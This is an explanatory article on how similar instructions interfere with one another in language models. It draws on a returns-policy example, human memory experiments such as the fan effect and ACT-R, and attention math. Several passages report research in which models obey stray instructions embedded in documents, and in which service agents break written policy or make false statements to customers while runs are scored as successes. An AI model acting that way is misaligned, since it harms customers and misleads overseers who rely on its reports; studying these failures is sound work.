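# Interference between similar instructions in language models

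## What does it mean for two instructions to interfere?

Interference between instructions occurs when a language model makes worse use of one written instruction because a similar one is also present, or because the model learned a similar one earlier. The term comes from the psychology of memory, where it refers to people's tendency to mix up similar things. Language models may or may not share this tendency. The question has some practical importance because companies now control these models largely by writing instructions for them, and long sets of instructions tend to contain similar ones.

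A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. The text it can draw on while doing so is its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens the window to a working memory, distinct from the much larger body of text that the model saw in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a size of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and a fifth of that holds about 500 pages. A shop's whole policy manual fits, so lack of space is rarely the reason a model misapplies a line of it. However, Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

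A system prompt is text that a developer places in the context window ahead of the conversation to set the model's task and rules. Users normally don't see it. A specification is any written document of instructions for how a model should behave, including system prompts, policy manuals and the rules that AI developers publish. One published example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganized in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models toward that document but writes it mainly for human readers, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Instructions can therefore reach a model through training as well as through the context window, and similar instructions could in principle interfere by either route.

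### A returns policy with two rules

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service model, and its system prompt contains these two lines:

- Opened items: store credit within 30 days.
- Unopened items: full refund within 60 days.

The lines have the same form, and their triggers, "opened" and "unopened," differ by two letters. "Opened" is the cue, the part of the situation that the model must use to find the relevant rule. When an item is opened, the line about unopened items is a competitor, a similar line that appears alongside the right one but doesn't apply.

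*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI agents, includes a task of this sort. A customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds on five items from a single order, and the agent has to apply the store's policy to each item separately. In a variant of the task, the return window is 45 days instead of the 30 the agent might have expected, which makes one item refundable.

A customer writes to the shop on day 20 about headphones that she has taken out of the box. The right answer is store credit. If the model sends her to the manufacturer and never mentions store credit, it has made an omission, because it has not applied the relevant instruction at all. If it offers a "full refund within 60 days", it has made a substitution, applying a similar instruction in place of the right one. If it offers a "full refund within 30 days", it has made a recombination, joining the remedy from one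 line with the time limit from the other to form a rule that the shop never wrote.

Omissions are weak evidence of interference because a model can overlook a line for many reasons. The other two errors are stronger evidence because the wrong content has an identifiable source. Recombination closely resembles an error in human perception called illusory conjunction. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* describes this error, in which a person who saw a red triangle and a blue square may report that the triangle was blue.

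Telling a substitution from a recombination can be harder than in the headphones example. Without the time limits, each rule in the policy has one condition and one action: opened items get store credit, and unopened items get a full refund. If the shop's log shows a full refund for an opened item, the model may have applied the whole rule for unopened items (a substitution), or it may have found the right condition and attached the wrong action to it (a recombination), which amounts to a new rule, "opened items: full refund". Both errors leave the same entry in the log. The model's reply might help if it includes a reason, such as "since your item is unopened...", although the reason a model gives for an action may not be what produced it.

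Putting the time limits back helps only some of the time. Assume that the model refuses any request outside the window it has in mind, and that the log holds only the action it took:

| Rule the model applies to an opened item | Action on day 20 | Action on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit within 30 days (correct) | Store credit | Refusal |
| Full refund within 60 days (substitution) | Full refund | Full refund |
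| Full refund within 30 days (recombination) | Full refund | Refusal |
| Store credit within 60 days (recombination) | Store credit | Store credit |

The substitution and the first recombination produce the same response on day 20. Their responses differ on day 45, but there the first recombination produces the same refusal as the correct rule, so the error goes undetected. The second recombination goes undetected on day 20. To tell these errors apart, an experimenter has to choose test cases on which their responses differ, or ask the model to state the rule it is applying.

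Psychologists have the same trouble with people. In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) showed participants six ellipses, then gave them the tilt of one and asked where it had been. People sometimes gave the location of a different ellipse. Such a "swap" could mean that they had picked the wrong ellipse but remembered its tilt and location correctly, or that they had lost track of which tilt went with which location. A single answer can't show which happened, so the researchers varied how elongated the ellipses were, which changed how precisely people could remember the tilts. Swaps became more frequent as memory for the tilts became less precise, and a simulation based on that imprecision predicted how often they occurred. This suggests that people picked the wrong item with its features still correctly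 paired, which is the human counterpart of a substitution.

Coarse scoring can hide errors in language models too. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) gave models a text of random words and rules for replacing some of them. An earlier version of the score counted only the words that a rule covered. Dipankar Sarkar checked the remaining words, which should have stayed unchanged, in answers from GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Of the answers that changed any of these words, 66% had a perfect score on the words that a rule covered. In 95% of the changes, the new word was the output of one of the rules, so the model had applied a rule where none applied. Sarkar could use only answers whose line structure had survived, which favours the less damaged ones. Kutomanov now scores these "misfires" separately from badly executed rules and from losing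 one's place in the text. The equivalent in the shop would be a model that applies the rule for unopened items to a gift card that the policy doesn't cover.

### Similar triggers and restated requirements

The two lines of the returns policy are near-duplicates because they have similar triggers but different actions. The shop needs both, so it can reword them or move them apart, but it can't delete either.

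Near-duplicates also arise when one requirement appears more than once with small differences. Say the shop's system prompt has "opened items: store credit within 30 days of purchase" near the top. Another employee later adds a section on electronics that includes "store credit on opened goods up to 30 days after delivery", without meaning to create a second rule. For most requests, both lines lead to the same answer. But if a parcel takes a week to arrive and the customer writes in 33 days after purchase, the answer depends on which line the model uses. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found such restatements in a real coding agent's system prompt and counted them separately from direct contradictions.

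Errors are slightly harder to classify when one instruction restates another. When two rules have similar triggers, each item has a right rule, and using the other one is a substitution. When a requirement is restated, someone first has to decide which version the shop meant. Until then, an observer can say only that the model's behaviour varies with the wording it follows.

### Contradiction, overload and stray text

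Two instructions contradict each other when no action can satisfy both. The shop's two returns rules never do, because no item is opened and unopened at the same time. As part of its method, *Beyond Similarity* (2026) prompts a language model to compare pairs of rules and label how they relate. It reserves the label "conflict" for pairs where following both rules would lead to incompatible behaviour, and "duplicate" for pairs with substantially the same condition. The returns rules fit neither label, so an auditor looking for conflicts and duplicates would be right to pass them, as the policy's logic is sound. If the rules cause trouble, it is because they are easy to confuse.

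Ranking instructions by authority, the usual way to resolve a contradiction, doesn't help here either. OpenAI gives every instruction in its framework an authority level, and when instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher authority. But both lines of the returns policy come from the same shop with the same authority, and each is correct for its own items, so ranking them would be a mistake. The restated requirement is closer to a borderline case, because the shop's instructions do contradict each other for the late parcel on day 33.

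A model may also fail because it has too many instructions to follow, whether or not any of them are alike. Researchers can measure this instruction load with unrelated rules, as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) does with single-word replacements such as "lake" to "stone". In ordinary prompts the causes mix, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes declining compliance partly to instructions that are hard to satisfy together and partly to the number of instructions. The definition of interference suggests a test for the returns policy. The shop could delete the line about unopened items and see whether the model handles opened items better, then replace the deleted line with an unrelated one of the same length, such as a line about gift wrapping. If the errors return with the gift-wrapping line, the problem is load, but if they return only with the line about unopened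 items, similarity is the more likely cause.

Some text in the input looks like an instruction but isn't one the model should follow. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built DIM-Bench, a set of 2,000 items in which the text that a model must translate, proofread or rewrite is itself a question or a task. None of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, reliably treated it as plain text. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid harmless notes such as "Output as JSON" in reference documents for their benchmark DistractionIF. Within the Qwen3 family of models (without step-by-step reasoning), the pass rate fell from 65.97% for the smallest to 37.6% for the largest. In both benchmarks the model's mistake is to obey text that has no authority over it, whereas the competing instruction in the returns policy is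 a genuine rule that the model is right to obey when an item is unopened.

### A failure that looks like obedience

When a model applies a rule wrongly, there is often no error message, because the tools it uses to act may carry out any well-formed request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this in a simulated airline service desk, where the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the airline's written policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts but succeeded five times out of five on only 8% of the tasks, so one successful run is a poor predictor of the next. The stronger GPT-5.2 did better but still attempted changes that the policy forbade. Automatic checks placed in front of the tools blocked at least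 one action in 43 of its 250 runs.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on retail and airline tasks that a standard benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the task area, contained some violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Both this study and the airline one show that a model can break a written policy without the outcome revealing it, but neither tested similar rules separately, and the violations surely have many causes.

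Substitution can also be harder to detect than recombination. One of the checks Cao and colleagues define is whether the agent's claims about policy are contained in the policy it received. Taken literally, a bare "full refund within 60 days" passes that check, because those words are in the policy. A separate check, on whether the agent's actions comply with the rules, would have to catch the error. A supervisor can more easily spot the recombined "full refund within 30 days", because searching the policy for it will find nothing.

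*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from stored memories, lists a very similar hazard among its customer-service risks. An agent remembers a "7-day no-reason return" rule and extends it to used or damaged goods. In the example, a customer wants to return shoes that they bought five days ago and scuffed outdoors. The rule is real and the purchase falls within the seven days, so the agent could cite both to justify accepting the return.

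Customers won't reliably report the mistake. The owner of the opened headphones got more than the policy allows and has no reason to complain. A customer with an unopened pair who hears "store credit within 30 days" has lost money, but if he looks up the policy, he will find that line and may well assume it applies to him.

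## What did memory experiments on people find?

Psychologists have studied interference in people since the 1890s, and one of their earliest experiments is also one of the closest to rule following. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, describes how John Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. Bergström then moved the piles to new positions and had people sort the reshuffled deck again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept putting cards where the piles had been. Each card was a cue for both an old action and a new one, so putting a card in its old position was a substitution.

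Tiredness could also have caused the slowdown, so Bergström ran a control in which the second deck carried different words or pictures. People sorted it about as fast as the first. The slowdown in the original experiment also shrank as the gap between the two sorts grew from 3 seconds to 8 minutes. Bergström concluded that the old associations persisted and interfered with the new ones.

### One cue, two answers

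Later researchers mostly replaced the cards with pairs of words. In an example from Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, a participant learns a list of pairs such as "cat – tree", then a second list that pairs "cat" with "glass". This design is usually called AB-AC, where A is the cue and B and C are its two answers.

The same two lists can measure interference in either direction, depending on which answer the experimenter asks for:

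| Group | Learns first | Learns second | Must answer "cat" with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, experimental | cat – tree | cat – glass | glass |
| Proactive, control | nothing | cat – glass | glass |
| Retroactive, experimental | cat – tree | cat – glass | tree |
| Retroactive, control | cat – tree | nothing | tree |

Proactive interference occurs when earlier material makes later material harder to remember, and retroactive interference is the reverse. Researchers measure both by subtracting the experimental group's score from the control group's. For example, if people who learned only the second list, which includes "cat – glass", recall eight pairs out of ten, and people who learned both lists recall five, the proactive interference is three pairs.

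A control group that learns nothing extra has an easier task because it has less to remember and no competing material. A stricter control learns a second list with unrelated cues, such as "lamp – glass", just as Bergström's control sorted a second deck. The gift-wrapping line in the test of the returns policy serves the same purpose.

The two cues only need to be similar. The encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting* uses A′ for a second cue that is anywhere from generally similar to the first to essentially the same. One of its examples is learning to drive in the United States and then in England, where the cars are much alike but the right responses differ. For a new shop assistant memorizing the returns policy, "opened" and "unopened" would be A and A′.

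Psychologists agreed that learning one list can interfere with remembering another long before they agreed on the cause. John McGeoch argued in 1932 that answers attached to the same cue compete, so that one blocks another during recall. In 1940, Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin had people learn two lists and then relearn the first. The more people had practiced the second list, the worse they did on the first, as McGeoch's theory predicted. But after a lot of practice on the second list, they gave fewer of its answers by mistake when relearning the first. Competition alone should have produced more of these mistakes, so Melton and Irwin proposed that people also unlearn the first list while they study the second.

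An intrusion is a substitution, so their result affects how much a count of errors can show. An experimenter who counted only substitutions would have concluded that interference was falling when it was rising, because more and more of the missing answers were omissions. An omission alone is weak evidence of interference, but if a control group that never saw the competitor makes fewer omissions, the difference is evidence of interference.

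In 1959, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood tried to remove competition from the test by giving people the cue and asking for both answers, so nobody had to choose between them. The more people practiced the second list, the more of its answers they recalled and the fewer they recalled from the first, which suggested that the older answers had become harder to reach. Barnes and Underwood compared this to extinction in animal learning, where an animal stops making a response that no longer brings a reward but may make it again later. On this view, the old answers should recover and proactive interference should grow gradually after the second list.

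Researchers had lost patience with that theory and others like it by 1970, according to Wixted (2004) in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*. He cites a 1966 experiment by Norman Slamecka in which people did not unlearn old associations as they learned new ones. The AB-AC effect itself is robust, though it depends on the setting. In a 1951 experiment that MacLeod describes, the second list interfered less with memory of the first when people learned the two lists in two distinctive rooms instead of one.

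### How similar, and how many?

Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who named retroactive interference in 1900, claimed that similarity did not affect it. Edward Robinson tested the claim in 1920 by having 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three more minutes on a second task. Studying more four-digit numbers hurt recall considerably. Multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, and reading prose did much less harm.

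In 1931, McGeoch and William McDonald tested several degrees of similarity. Participants learned a list of ten words perfectly, then spent ten minutes either resting or learning new material: numbers, nonsense syllables, unrelated adjectives, words opposite in meaning to the originals, or synonyms of them. Recall of the original list fell with each increase in similarity, from about four words after rest to about one after synonyms, according to Simply Psychology. All the groups waited the same ten minutes, so time can't explain the differences.

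Opposites interfered with memory more than unrelated adjectives did, but less than synonyms. A pair such as "opened" and "unopened" may therefore still cause interference, even though the words have opposite meanings. Opposites belong to the same topic and appear in the same sentences, which seems to make them similar enough to interfere in memory. But McGeoch and McDonald's participants learned single words with no action attached, so the experiment shows only that similar words are hard to keep apart and provides little evidence about choosing between two rules.

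Similarity is hard to measure precisely. Robinson himself came to doubt that anyone could measure it well enough to study its effects properly. McGeoch and McDonald could rank their materials by common sense, but they had no numerical measure of how similar the materials were.

In 1957, Underwood compared published experiments that disagreed widely about how fast people forget. A day after learning a list well enough to recall it perfectly once, participants had forgotten about 20% of it in some studies and nearly 80% in others, although the materials and the students were much the same. The number of lists participants had already learned in the laboratory explained nearly all of the variation. People who had learned no earlier lists recalled 70% to 80% of the new one after 24 hours, whereas people who had learned 20 earlier lists recalled about 20%.

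This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the number of lists matters by itself. Nearly all the lists consisted of nonsense syllables, so each earlier list increased both the amount people had learned and the amount that resembled the target. Underwood thought similarity was one of the most critical factors in forgetting, but his comparison across studies couldn't separate its effect from that of quantity.

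Underwood also included only studies in which people had learned the earlier lists in concentrated sessions, a restriction he mentioned in a single sentence. In later experiments with Bruce Ekstrand, he found no proactive interference when people spread the earlier learning over four days. Wixted takes this as a sign that AB-AC experiments explain forgetting in the laboratory better than forgetting in ordinary life. He also notes that people remember a list better if they sleep after learning it than if they stay awake, even though most of what they do while awake is unlike the list. In his view, forming any new memory can disrupt a recent one that has not yet stabilized.

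In a 1977 study outside the laboratory, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked rugby players to name the teams they had played that season. The number of games a player had played since a given match predicted recall, not how long ago the match was. The later games were similar to the earlier ones, but they were also new memories. Because the study had no comparison with an equally busy but dissimilar activity, it doesn't show whether the similarity mattered.

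Wixted's criticism concerns how much of all forgetting comes from competing answers. It doesn't settle what happens when two answers share a cue. Learning a whole returns policy in one morning, as a shop assistant might, is also more like the concentrated laboratory sessions than like picking up facts over several years.

### Recovery when the category changes

Delos Wickens found a way to vary the similarity of items while holding their number constant. A participant reads three words from one category, such as fruits, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall the words. Over the next few trials, recall of new words from the same category gets worse. The decline can be steep even with simple material. When Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood used groups of consonants in 1962, recall at the longer delays levelled off at 99% on the first trial and 58% by the third.

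On the fourth trial, half of the participants get three more fruits and the other half get three animals. Both groups have already seen the same nine fruits, yet the group with animals remembers much more. Its recall returns almost to the level of the first trial, according to Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012). Wickens called this release from proactive interference. It is stronger evidence than Underwood's comparison that similarity matters separately from quantity, because if only the number of earlier words mattered, both groups would have the same score on the fourth trial.

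In a 1970 review, Wickens proposed that the more psychologically similar two classes of material are, the more they interfere with each other. Criss and Salamao (2018) still treat this claim as an influence on their work. To find out which similarities matter, Wickens looked at how much recall recovered when the words changed. Changing their meaning, such as by switching to a new semantic category, usually produced a large recovery, while changing their length usually didn't. A 1965 experiment on short-term memory found that letters that sound alike also interfered with each other.

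Criss and Salamao point out that the category changes both when people study the words and when they recall them, so the recovery could arise at either stage. John Gardiner, Fergus Craik and J. Birtwistle had avoided this problem in 1972. Their participants saw the names of outdoor games on three trials and the names of indoor games on the fourth. The change was subtle, and hardly anyone benefited from it without being told about it. People did benefit if the experimenter pointed it out before they saw the fourth set, and they benefited just as much if they were told only at recall.

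The late hint could not change the words or how people had studied them, so it must have helped people search their memory. A person looking for "indoor games" can skip the outdoor ones. By 1981 Wickens had also accepted that retrieval played a critical part in the effect.

### The fan effect

The experiments described so far mostly measured how much people could recall, which can miss interference when the test is easy. In 1914, Rosa Heine found strong retroactive interference when people had to recall nonsense syllables but none when they only had to recognize them. In 1974, the psychologist John R. Anderson instead timed people's answers to questions about facts they knew perfectly.

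Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes the experiment. Participants memorized 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A doctor is in the bank". Another sentence put a fireman in the park, and two were about a lawyer, who was in the park in one and in the church in the other.

Each person and place appeared in one, two or three sentences, and this number is called its fan. In the examples, "doctor" has a fan of one, while "lawyer" and "park" each have a fan of two. Participants answered questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they could answer them all correctly. They then took a timed test, in which a sentence appeared on a screen and they pressed one key if they had studied it and another if they hadn't.

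The sentences they had not studied were recombinations. "The doctor is in the park" joins a person from one studied sentence to a place from another, so both words are familiar and only the pairing is wrong. The average times, in seconds, were:

| Sentences about the place | Studied: person fan 1 | Studied: person fan 2 | Studied: person fan 3 | Recombined: person fan 1 | Recombined: person fan 2 | Recombined: person fan 3 |
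|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 | 1.197 | 1.221 | 1.264 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 | 1.250 | 1.356 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 | 1.262 | 1.471 | 1.465 |

People took about a quarter of a second longer to accept a studied sentence when its person and place had each appeared in three studied sentences than when each had appeared in only one. Rejecting a new pairing of a studied person and place slowed by a similar amount, and took about a tenth of a second longer on average than accepting a studied sentence. The times didn't rise at every step, but they clearly tended to increase with the number of studied sentences for both people and places.

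Participants made few errors. Anderson attributes most of them to the pressure to answer quickly, because participants usually corrected themselves as soon as they had pressed the wrong key. So they very rarely believed they had studied a recombined sentence, but they took longer to reject one whose parts had appeared in many other sentences.

People mix up two facts more easily when the facts have an element in common, even when each fact is no harder to recognize correctly. In an experiment by David King and Anderson, people learned pairs of sentences that shared a subject, such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", and other pairs that shared nothing. They then saw a verb with a noun and had to say whether the two came from the same sentence. A shared subject made no difference for correct combinations such as "touched debutante", but it made people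 much slower and led to more errors for false ones such as "touched lawyer".

Learning new facts can also slow the retrieval of facts learned long ago. Clayton Lewis and Anderson taught people invented statements about famous figures, such as that George Washington wrote *Tom Sawyer*, and told them to treat these as true in a fantasy world. The more invented facts people had learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm a real one, such as that Washington crossed the Delaware. They still confirmed real facts faster than invented ones, presumably because they had encountered the real ones much more often.

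### The ACT-R account

Anderson's explanation is that a cue has a limited amount of activation to share among the facts attached to it. When someone reads "lawyer", activation spreads from that word to everything the person has learned about lawyers, and the more facts there are, the less each receives. A fact with less activation takes longer to retrieve. ACT-R, the computer model of human cognition that grew out of this work, expresses the idea in two equations. The activation of a fact is

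A = B + Σ W × (S − ln fan)

and the time to respond is

T = I + F × e^(−A)

B is the fact's base level, which is higher for facts used often or recently. The sum runs over the cues in the question, here the person and the place. W is the weight of attention on a cue, S is the strength the cue would have if it belonged to only one fact, and "ln fan" is the natural logarithm of the number of facts that share the cue. I is the time taken by everything except retrieval, such as reading the sentence and pressing the key, and F converts activation into seconds.

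The following values are illustrative and don't come from fitting the model to Anderson's data. Let B = 0, S = 1.5, I = 0.85 seconds and F = 0.6 seconds, with a weight of 0.5 on each of the two cues. If the person and the place each appear in one fact, ln 1 is zero, so

A = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5

T = 0.85 + 0.6 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.98 seconds

If each appears in three facts, ln 3 is about 1.10, so

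A = 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.10) + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.10) = 0.40

T = 0.85 + 0.6 × e^(−0.40) ≈ 1.25 seconds

The difference of 0.27 seconds is close to what Anderson observed. With these weights, retrieval time is proportional to the square root of the product of the two fans, so tripling both fans triples it, from 0.13 to 0.40 seconds. The total time rises by only about 27%, because reading the sentence and pressing the key take 0.85 seconds in both cases.

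The equations also show why practice helps. If the person has used all the facts enough to raise B from 0 to 1, the response times become 0.90 and 1.00 seconds, and the extra time for the larger fan drops from 0.27 to 0.10 seconds. Anderson found that this difference also shrank as people practised the same sentences five days a week for five weeks.

This partly resolves what Anderson calls the paradox of the expert. If every extra fact slows retrieval, experts should be the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. Yet people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a less famous senator about whom they presumably knew far less. People have had a great deal of practice recalling facts about famous people. The distribution of that practice also matters. In another of Anderson's experiments, when one fact accounted for half of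 all the practice on a person, people retrieved it about equally fast whether they had learned two facts about that person or four. Strong competition from the other facts slowed people down, so a fact that they seldom use interferes little with retrieving the others.

ACT-R's account of how people reject recombined sentences has changed since the early experiments. In Anderson's 1983 version, people waited to see whether activation from the sentence's two words met at a single fact, and they waited longer when the fans were large. Anderson and Reder (1999) argued in *The Fan Effect* that people instead retrieve a fact that partly matches and notice the mismatch. For example, someone who is asked whether the doctor was in the park might remember that the doctor was in the bank. On this view, a recombined sentence does bring a competing fact to mind, and people avoid accepting the sentence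 by checking it against that fact.

### How far does the slowdown go?

In *Modeling Fan Effects on the Time Course of Associative Recognition*, Schneider and Anderson (2012) examined whether a larger fan makes answers less accurate or only slower. They used a procedure that controls how long people have to respond. Participants must answer as soon as they get a signal, which comes at varying intervals after the question. Accuracy starts near chance, rises as people get more time, and then levels off. For well-learned material, a larger fan made accuracy rise more slowly but left the final level essentially unchanged, so people with enough time answered just as well. In their model, a larger fan could also lower the final level for briefly studied material.

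This would mean that near-duplicate rules are mainly a problem for a shop assistant who is rushed or hasn't learned the policy well. Otherwise, the customer only waits an extra quarter of a second for the right answer. The AB-AC experiments are less encouraging, because people in them often failed to produce the answer at all. The results may differ because AB-AC participants had to recall an answer from a cue, usually some time after learning it, whereas Anderson's participants judged complete sentences that they had just practised to perfection.

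In some cases the fan effect almost disappears. Radvansky and Zacks (1991), in *Mental Models and the Fan Effect*, had people learn where various objects were. When several objects were in one place, such as a potted plant and other things in a hotel, people retrieved each fact about as quickly as if the place had contained a single object. When one object was in several places, they slowed down as usual, even though both arrangements attach several facts to one word. Radvansky and Zacks argued that people build a mental model of each situation rather than storing the facts as separate links. All the objects in the hotel fit into one model, while a plant in a hotel, an airport and a library requires three, and searching through several models takes time.

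Gabriel Radvansky and colleagues extended the argument in 1993 with small places that only one person at a time could use, such as a telephone booth. It is hard to picture several people in one booth together, but one person can go from booth to booth. As the theory predicted, the slowdown was smaller for a person with several places than for a place with several people.

Anderson and Reder replied that ACT-R could account for these results without mental models, because people may give more attention to one cue than to the other. With the same illustrative values, but a weight (W) of 0.7 for the object and 0.3 for the place, raising the object's fan from one to three adds about 0.16 seconds, while raising the place's fan by the same amount adds about 0.05 seconds. Unequal weights could therefore produce a difference that looks like evidence for two kinds of mental picture.

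The reply is plausible, but researchers can explain almost any asymmetry if they can adjust a weight after seeing the results. A better test is to change what people attend to and predict the result. Anderson, Reder and two colleagues later did this. One group learned facts by person, with a photograph of each, and another learned them by place on a grid. If people combine facts into one model when they organize them around something, as Radvansky proposed, the fan effect should have been smaller for the focus of each group's learning. It was larger. In the group that focused on people, each extra fact about a person slowed responses by 98 milliseconds, compared with 63 for each extra fact about a place. In the group that focused on places, the figures were 118 milliseconds for places and 73 for people.

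This favours ACT-R on the role of attention, but it doesn't rule out every benefit from integration. The photographs and grid directed people's attention, but may not have given them a situation in which the facts made sense together. Anderson himself had noted that fan effects shrink when people can judge whether a statement is consistent with what they know, rather than whether they studied that exact statement. Likewise, a shop assistant may find it easier to remember that opened goods are hard to resell, and work out the remedy from that, than to retrieve one of two separate lines.

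### When only the meaning is similar

In Anderson's experiments, a word's fan grows only when that same word appears in several facts. The near-duplicates in the returns policy don't quite fit this description, because "opened" and "unopened" are different words. By a strict count, each belongs to just one rule, so any slowdown should come only from the words the two rules share.

*The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports two experiments in Dutch that address this gap. The first repeated Anderson's design and found the usual effect. The second replaced the repeated words with different words of similar meaning. People still took longer to recognize a sentence when more of the other facts contained words similar in meaning to its own, so similarity of meaning was enough to produce the interference.

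The researchers chose the words using a vector-space model, which represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can therefore use the lists to measure similarity, at least in meaning, which Robinson thought nobody could do.

The paper also connects these models to ACT-R through a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which indicates how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. For a cue and a fact, it is the logarithm of the fact's probability given the cue, divided by its probability overall. Suppose someone has learned m facts and needs each of them equally often. The overall probability of any one is 1/m. If a cue belongs to n of those facts, the probability of each, given the cue, is 1/n. The result is

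ln((1/n) ÷ (1/m)) = ln m − ln n

which is the S − ln fan of the ACT-R equation, with S equal to ln m. The logarithm of the fan therefore reflects how little a widely shared cue reveals about which fact a person needs. In at least some vector-space models, the similarity between two words approximates the same quantity. A cue should thus activate facts about its near-synonyms to some extent, even if nobody ever learned to link them.

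The paper reports that people were slower and less accurate when there were more similar concepts. The evidence for slowing is stronger, because accuracy in the second experiment was high in every condition, which left little room for a decline. The test was also whether people recognized sentences about who was where. An experiment on near-duplicate rules would have to ask people what they should do instead.

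### Rules that people can recite but ignore

Memorizing a sentence is different from following an instruction. The closest human evidence on instructions comes from research on goal neglect, in which a person ignores part of a task despite being able to say exactly what it requires. In one task, people see pairs of letters or digits side by side and are told to read out the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign shows which side to watch next. Some people ignore the sign on trial after trial, yet can explain its meaning correctly when asked.

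Duncan, Parr, Woolgar and colleagues (2008), in *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g*, investigated what makes people more likely to neglect part of a task. People neglected more when the whole set of instructions they had received at the start was more complex. Making one part of the task more demanding didn't cause them to neglect another. In the most telling comparison, two groups did the same trials, but one had also heard rules for an additional task. The experimenter told that group it would not need the extra rules for the trials ahead, yet its members still neglected more of the rules that did apply.

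The researchers suggest that people turn instructions into a "task model", an organized set of the facts and rules for the job. As the task model grows more complex, its parts compete for a place in it, and a person may stop using a vulnerable part while still remembering it. This neglect was closely related to general intelligence, and people who scored lower on intelligence tests showed more of it. MacLeod reports a similar pattern for word lists, with people who have a larger working memory suffering less from proactive interference.

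Telling people to disregard some material seems to only partly stop it from interfering with their memory of the rest. In a 1965 experiment by William Muther, people saw 20 items and were told they could forget ten of them. They remembered the other ten better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who had seen only ten.

Goal neglect shows that people can recite a rule and still fail to follow it, so a test of recall can't replace a test of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of similarity between rules, because the extra rules in Duncan's experiments belonged to a different task and were not near-duplicates of the ones people ignored. The results point instead to the complexity of the instructions as a whole. People also typically made errors of omission, carrying on as if the sign had never appeared. In Bergström's card sorting, by contrast, the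 old and new instructions used the same cards and differed only in where each card went, and people made substitutions.

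## What do these findings predict for a language model?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that look up earlier text through an operation called attention. Attention works by matching, much as people seem to recall things from a cue. Its formula is simple enough to give a rough estimate of how much a similar rule should interfere with the right one.

### Retrieval by match

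Take the customer with the opened headphones. The context window holds the shop's policy and her message, and the model is about to write the remedy. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each perform their own lookup. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers, the query. For every token so far, it also has a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information it may pass on. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the calculation:

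1. The head multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is that token's score.
2. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. It multiplies each value by its weight and passes on the sum.

The model learns during training how to compute queries and keys, so which ones match well depends on what helped it predict text. Two rules that look alike to a reader could therefore have quite different keys.

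Because the weights sum to 1, any weight that one token gains must come from the others. The line about unopened items can therefore take weight from the line about opened items without contradicting it.

### The weight on the right rule

Suppose, for simplicity, that each rule is a single item with a single score. The right rule scores s, and n competitors each score g lower. The softmax gives the right rule a weight of

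w = e^s / (e^s + n × e^(s − g))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves

w = 1 / (1 + n × e^(−g))

Only the number of competitors and the gap matter:

| Gap (g) | 1 competitor | 5 competitors | 20 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Five competitors with a gap of 1 take more weight from the right rule than 20 competitors with a gap of 3. Narrowing the gap by 1 does as much harm as multiplying the number of competitors by e, or about 2.7. Text that hardly matches the query does very little harm. Even a thousand competitors with a gap of 10 leave the right rule with a weight of 0.96, so on this picture a long policy isn't a problem in itself.

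Bansal and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the target's weight can't exceed 1 / (1 + n × e^(−g)) if at least n tokens score within g of the target, whatever else the text contains. They also show that the gap needed to guarantee a given weight grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In the simplified formula, keeping the weight at 0.95 requires a gap of 2.9 against one competitor, 5.9 against 20, and 7.5 against 100.

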